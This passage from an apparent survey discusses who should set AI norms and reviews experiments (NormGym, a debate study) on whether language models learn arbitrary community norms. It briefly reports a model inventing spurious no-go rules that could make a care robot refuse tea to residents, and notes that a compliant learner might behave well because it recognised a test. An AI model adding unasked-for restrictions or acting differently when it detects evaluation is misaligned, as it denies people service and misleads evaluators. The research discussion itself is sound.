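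This suggests a test in which researchers train a system on ordinary moral and conventional judgements, then train it again with the judgements reversed. The system should change its judgements about what to wear to a meeting but still reject hitting people with a bat. Olson (2025) later developed the principles into a formal moral reasoner in *A Formal Theory of Norms* and tested it on reversed judgements in what he called an "Inverted World".

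Olson raises a serious objection to his own proposal. The principles have authority only because the programmers put them there, so the system is still deferring to people, in this case the programmers. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but he accepts that the objection needs more work. Abstract principles are also harder to apply. "Don't harm others" protects Mr Osei only if the robot recognises that shunning harms him. And if the programmers make a mistake in the principles, data can't correct it, because the principles are fixed to stop trolls from changing them.

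### Who should set the limits?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether the people affected by an AI system or experts in ethics should decide its norms. If experts could prove which norms were correct, they would be justified in imposing them. But reasonable people disagree about norms, and about whether there are facts that make some norms correct. Supporters of democracy hope to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

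One argument for democracy is that it produces better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 independent voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters are independent, which people who share a prejudice aren't, and that there is a correct answer, which is itself in doubt. And it applies to experts voting among themselves as well as to the public.

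Steingrüber and Baum find the argument that expert rule can be illegitimate coercion more promising. If designers who object to meat build a shopping assistant that refuses to buy it, they impose their values on its user. Steingrüber and Baum add that this isn't coercion if the user can easily buy meat elsewhere. Expert rule could therefore avoid the objection if people had a real choice among differently designed systems. A resident who depends on a care home's only robot has no such choice, so the argument for giving residents a say is stronger there than in an open market.

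Choosing norms democratically has its own difficulties. Somebody has to justify the voting rules before relying on the result, and people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too weak to restrain a system. For example, one principle in Huang and colleagues' public constitution is to choose the friendliest response, which would settle few hard cases.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all share the same values. In the care home, residents could decide where people queue and who gets the armchairs, while the law and outside experts set limits that no vote could override. The residents and the people setting the limits would still have to agree on who decides which questions. For example, the residents may consider seating at tea their own business, but Mr Osei may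 object that it stopped being so when they made him sit alone.

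## Testing whether a learner has picked up a community's norm

Before the care home relies on its robot, someone has to check that it has learned the residents' rules. Seeing it queue for tea is weak evidence. If it runs on a language model, its training text described many queues, so it might have waited its turn on the first morning without observing anyone. A better test is which side of the trolley it queues on, because it could not have learned this home's choice from text written elsewhere.

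### Why the norms should be arbitrary

Many existing tests use familiar norms. Social Chemistry, for example, has models reason about everyday situations using rules of thumb that people have written down. A high score shows that a model can apply common norms, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar one from the people who uphold it. Two experiments from late 2026 test learning directly, using silly rules that a model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such rules, including "move only on even-numbered turns", for their NormGym simulation. Wynn and colleagues used 48, including one that replaces "therefore" with the invented word "plok", in written debates.

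An arbitrary norm is no use as a test if a newcomer who doesn't know it follows it by accident. In the debates, newcomers most often followed the norm of writing at least three paragraphs, at 66 per cent, but language models often do that anyway. Li and colleagues guard against this by placing entrances, seats and doors so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A planning program that ignored norms reached every goal and broke the norm in every test.

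Arbitrary norms also make a test harder than much of real life, where people can guess many rules from their purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested that language models could supply such guesses. A model that can't infer the rule about even-numbered turns might still infer that residents dislike anyone blocking the television. A low score therefore shows a weakness in learning from evidence alone, but doesn't predict how often a robot would offend people in a care home.

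### Two hundred steps in a café

NormGym's newcomer joins a simulated café with up to nine other agents. It must reach two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The hidden norm belongs to one of four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by closing the left-hand door to everyone. Procedure norms restrict how or when agents move. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms divide seats and doors among agents, for example by shirt colour.

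The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it moves or waits, and writes down its best guess at the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1. Most of its neighbours comply, but one takes the shortest route regardless and so provides violations to learn from. After the last step, the researchers fix the newcomer's guess and run three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank. Each lasts at most 100 steps. The main measure is joint success:

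Joint = [both goals reached] × [no violations],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both conditions are necessary because an agent that never moves also never breaks a rule.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café (%) | Joint success in new layouts (%) | Goals reached in the café (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
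| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, simple network | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, convolutional network | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm stated | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled when the researchers stated the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the rules rather than following them. Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café, and they also struggled to reach their goals.

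The human result shows that people can solve the tasks, but not whether the typical participant beat Opus 5. Fifty people tried two norms each, which makes about four people per norm, and the table gives the best result for each norm. The best of several attempts overstates how well a typical person does. If four people each had an even chance of success, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time.

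The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Each model had one learning run per norm, and all six tests of that norm depend on that run. Opus 5's eleven-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol led on allocation norms, scoring 48.5 per cent in the café against 30.3 per cent for Opus 5.

The reinforcement learners had far more practice than the language models, because Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. A network earned 10 points for each goal and lost 20 for each violation, with smaller penalties for collisions and time. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly every goal in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With the penalties, they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they waited the whole time. They seem to have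 learned that moving was dangerous, but not which moves the norm forbade.

### Learning from one's own violations

Li and colleagues used a language model to judge how closely each written guess matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and incurring penalties. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

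In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, its neighbours made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept its guess until it received a penalty itself.

The way the experiment presents evidence may explain part of this asymmetry. In the published prompts, the newcomer's own penalties appear in a line of text, and its memory keeps up to five of them after they drop out of a ten-step window. A neighbour's penalty appears as a red X in the picture and enters the memory only if the model mentions it in its reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation. The 173 moves came at about three per step, so the current scene kept contradicting the model's guess.

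Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes. How a learner picks up a norm matters in a care home, where a robot that learns mainly by breaking rules has to offend people to improve. Joint success leaves out violations during the 200 learning steps, so a model that broke the norm thirty times before learning it can score as well as one that learned it by watching. Adding up sanction regret over the learning period would distinguish the two.

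Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing ability to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model whose joint success started at zero. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families, so it might train on a rule about the left door and be tested on one about the right door. Of the four kinds of exercise they compared, the most effective combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised joint success to 13.7 per cent.

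The 13.7 per cent figure is seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. Some of the gain may be unrelated to norms, since the share of goals reached also rose, from 23.5 to 44.1 per cent. The model did learn its exercises, correctly judging 83.6 per cent of other agents' moves on unfamiliar norms, compared with 53.4 per cent before training and 50 per cent for guessing. But even after training, its guesses at the norm hardly changed when it saw what happened to others. Training on judgement alone left joint success at zero, so a model can get better at recognising violations without getting better at avoiding them.

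### A debate with an unstated entry rule

Wynn and colleagues test the same ability in conversation. A newcomer and two established agents discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed their norm. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers more accurately when it can read the others' reasoning, so it gains from learning the norm. The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often as the questions go on.

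A newcomer with nothing but a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. A version that ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed as well. The researchers therefore added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group's norm and can run on a different model. They tried four designs:

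- Direct Edit reads transcripts of the established agents and makes the draft consistent with their patterns, without ever stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes a description of the norm from the transcripts and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the rule that explains the difference.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent takes the norm to be and how strongly that agent enforces it.

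The modules helped considerably, but some helped much more than others. Direct Edit did best on average, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit followed it 63 per cent of the time on Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent on the smaller Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every edit that follows. Direct Edit never formulates a rule, which is a problem for the test because it means a newcomer can follow a norm fairly well without having identified it.

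Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit component for norms, but some of the improvement may have come from differences in the instructions. The newcomer without a module was never told about a norm, only to find constructive ways of restarting the conversation if others wouldn't engage. The modules were asked for a hidden rule or for consistency with the group's patterns. One sentence telling the newcomer that the group had an unstated rule might have produced part of the improvement, and NormGym's prompts contain such a sentence. Neither experiment therefore shows that a model can reliably notice for itself that there is a norm to learn.

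The scores also depended on how easy a norm was to carry out. Newcomers followed norms that required a symbol or fixed phrase about 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact number of repetitions only 17 per cent of the time. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time and the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent. The Contrastive module's editing instructions required plain text without special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. Some of its failures may come from that instruction rather than from failing to identify the norm.

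### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues also tested their newcomer in groups where individual established agents had habits that the group didn't enforce. The versions of the newcomer that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the Theory of Mind module identified the norm, which was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required.

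The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are designed to direct attention to who gets refused, copied somewhat less. But versions that described the true norm more accurately didn't copy less, which suggests they were adding the right rule to a list of everything they had detected.

The 200-word limit penalized copying long-winded habits such as sonnets, but it didn't make the newcomers selective in the way that children are. Although the newcomer and its module were given the limit, accuracy and norm-following both fell for nearly every combination of module and model, including those with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest.

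The result is stronger evidence against the Contrastive module than against Direct Edit. Direct Edit was instructed to be consistent with the group's patterns, which included the habits, while the Contrastive module was instructed to find the minimal rule that explained the refusals.

Copying also occurs outside experiments. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) examined a public wiki's records and found that AI agents adopted visible conventions roughly in proportion to how often they encountered them.

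NormGym reports better results for a stronger model. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the model's neighbours an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. However, on a rule against using the bottom door, it took the pauses as evidence of a queueing rule and missed the rule about the door. Because the model had already mastered all eight norms, the test doesn't show how it handles irrelevant habits when the norm is hard to find.

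Joint success can also miss rules that the learner has invented. In Opus 5's final written guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules were spurious, often about areas that agents should keep out of. In one run, the model described a queue correctly but also invented an exit route and several no-go areas. An agent with such beliefs can score full marks as long as the invented rules don't stop it reaching its goals, but in a care home it might refuse to bring tea to people in half the common room.

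### How far the results carry

Both experiments give the learner clearer evidence of the norm than a care home would, because every violation brings an immediate response and the norm never changes during a run. But NormGym's scripted neighbours can't answer questions or give warnings, whereas a robot in the common room could ask whether a chair was free. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well a learner would pick up norms in real settings.

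The choice of models also limits these results. The fine-tuning results come from a model with 4 billion parameters, as do most of the debate results for the newcomer itself. The modules ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B, so the extensive copying may not occur in the strongest models. Neither experiment tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and apparently no one had published scores for newer models on either test by early December.

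A related benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, suggests that the scores could change quickly. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and goals by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 per cent when its set-up preserved its earlier reasoning. The games have no community or sanctions, so a model could excel at them and still overlook what happens to its neighbours. But the difference between the two scores is a reason to repeat NormGym with a longer memory before attributing its results to the models alone.

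### A sequence for an evaluator

A newcomer that behaves correctly may have learned the norm, copied its neighbours or worked out what benefits it most. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to tell such cases apart in groups of small language models playing a public goods game. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others typically gave and what was socially acceptable. By the end, agents agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable, a difference that their contributions alone would not have revealed.

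Asking the models questions also changed how they behaved. Contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10, depending on the model, when the researchers added the questions and fed the answers into later decisions. NormGym likewise asks newcomers for a guess at every step, and they might do worse if it didn't. An evaluator should therefore run some trials without questions.

The following steps go from easiest to hardest to establish. A failure at one step is hard to interpret unless the learner has passed the earlier ones.

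1. Find out whether the learner already knows the norm. Put the robot in a room with a tea trolley and no residents, and see which side it chooses. If it complies before it has any evidence, the rest of the test measures recall. Both experiments use arbitrary norms to avoid this, and NormGym also confirms that ignoring the norm leads to failure.

2. State the norm and see whether the learner follows it. NormGym includes this step for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed about one test in ten even with the rule in front of it. The norm-following rates in the debates don't separate trouble carrying out a rule from trouble discovering it.

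3. Withhold the norm and see whether the learner infers it. Both experiments reach this step, although they tell the learner or its module what to look for. An evaluator should also count the violations along the way, and test a robot that has only watched before letting it make its own mistakes.

4. Add habits that nobody enforces. The debates test this most thoroughly, and most of their newcomers fail. NormGym's check covers one model and eight norms.

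5. Change the surroundings. NormGym does this with new layouts, where Opus 5 lost only four points. The debates continually change the question, but not the kind of task. Neither experiment moves a newcomer to a second community with the opposite rule, as when a robot leaves a home that queues on the left for one that queues on the right.

6. Remove the punishment and make violations pay. Neither experiment reaches this step. In NormGym, a single violation loses 20 points, as much as both goals earn together, so a newcomer that cares only about its score has no reason to break a norm it has understood. In the debates, breaking the norm loses the newcomer the help it needs. An evaluator would have to leave some violations unmarked and reward them, and even then a learner that complied might have recognised the test.
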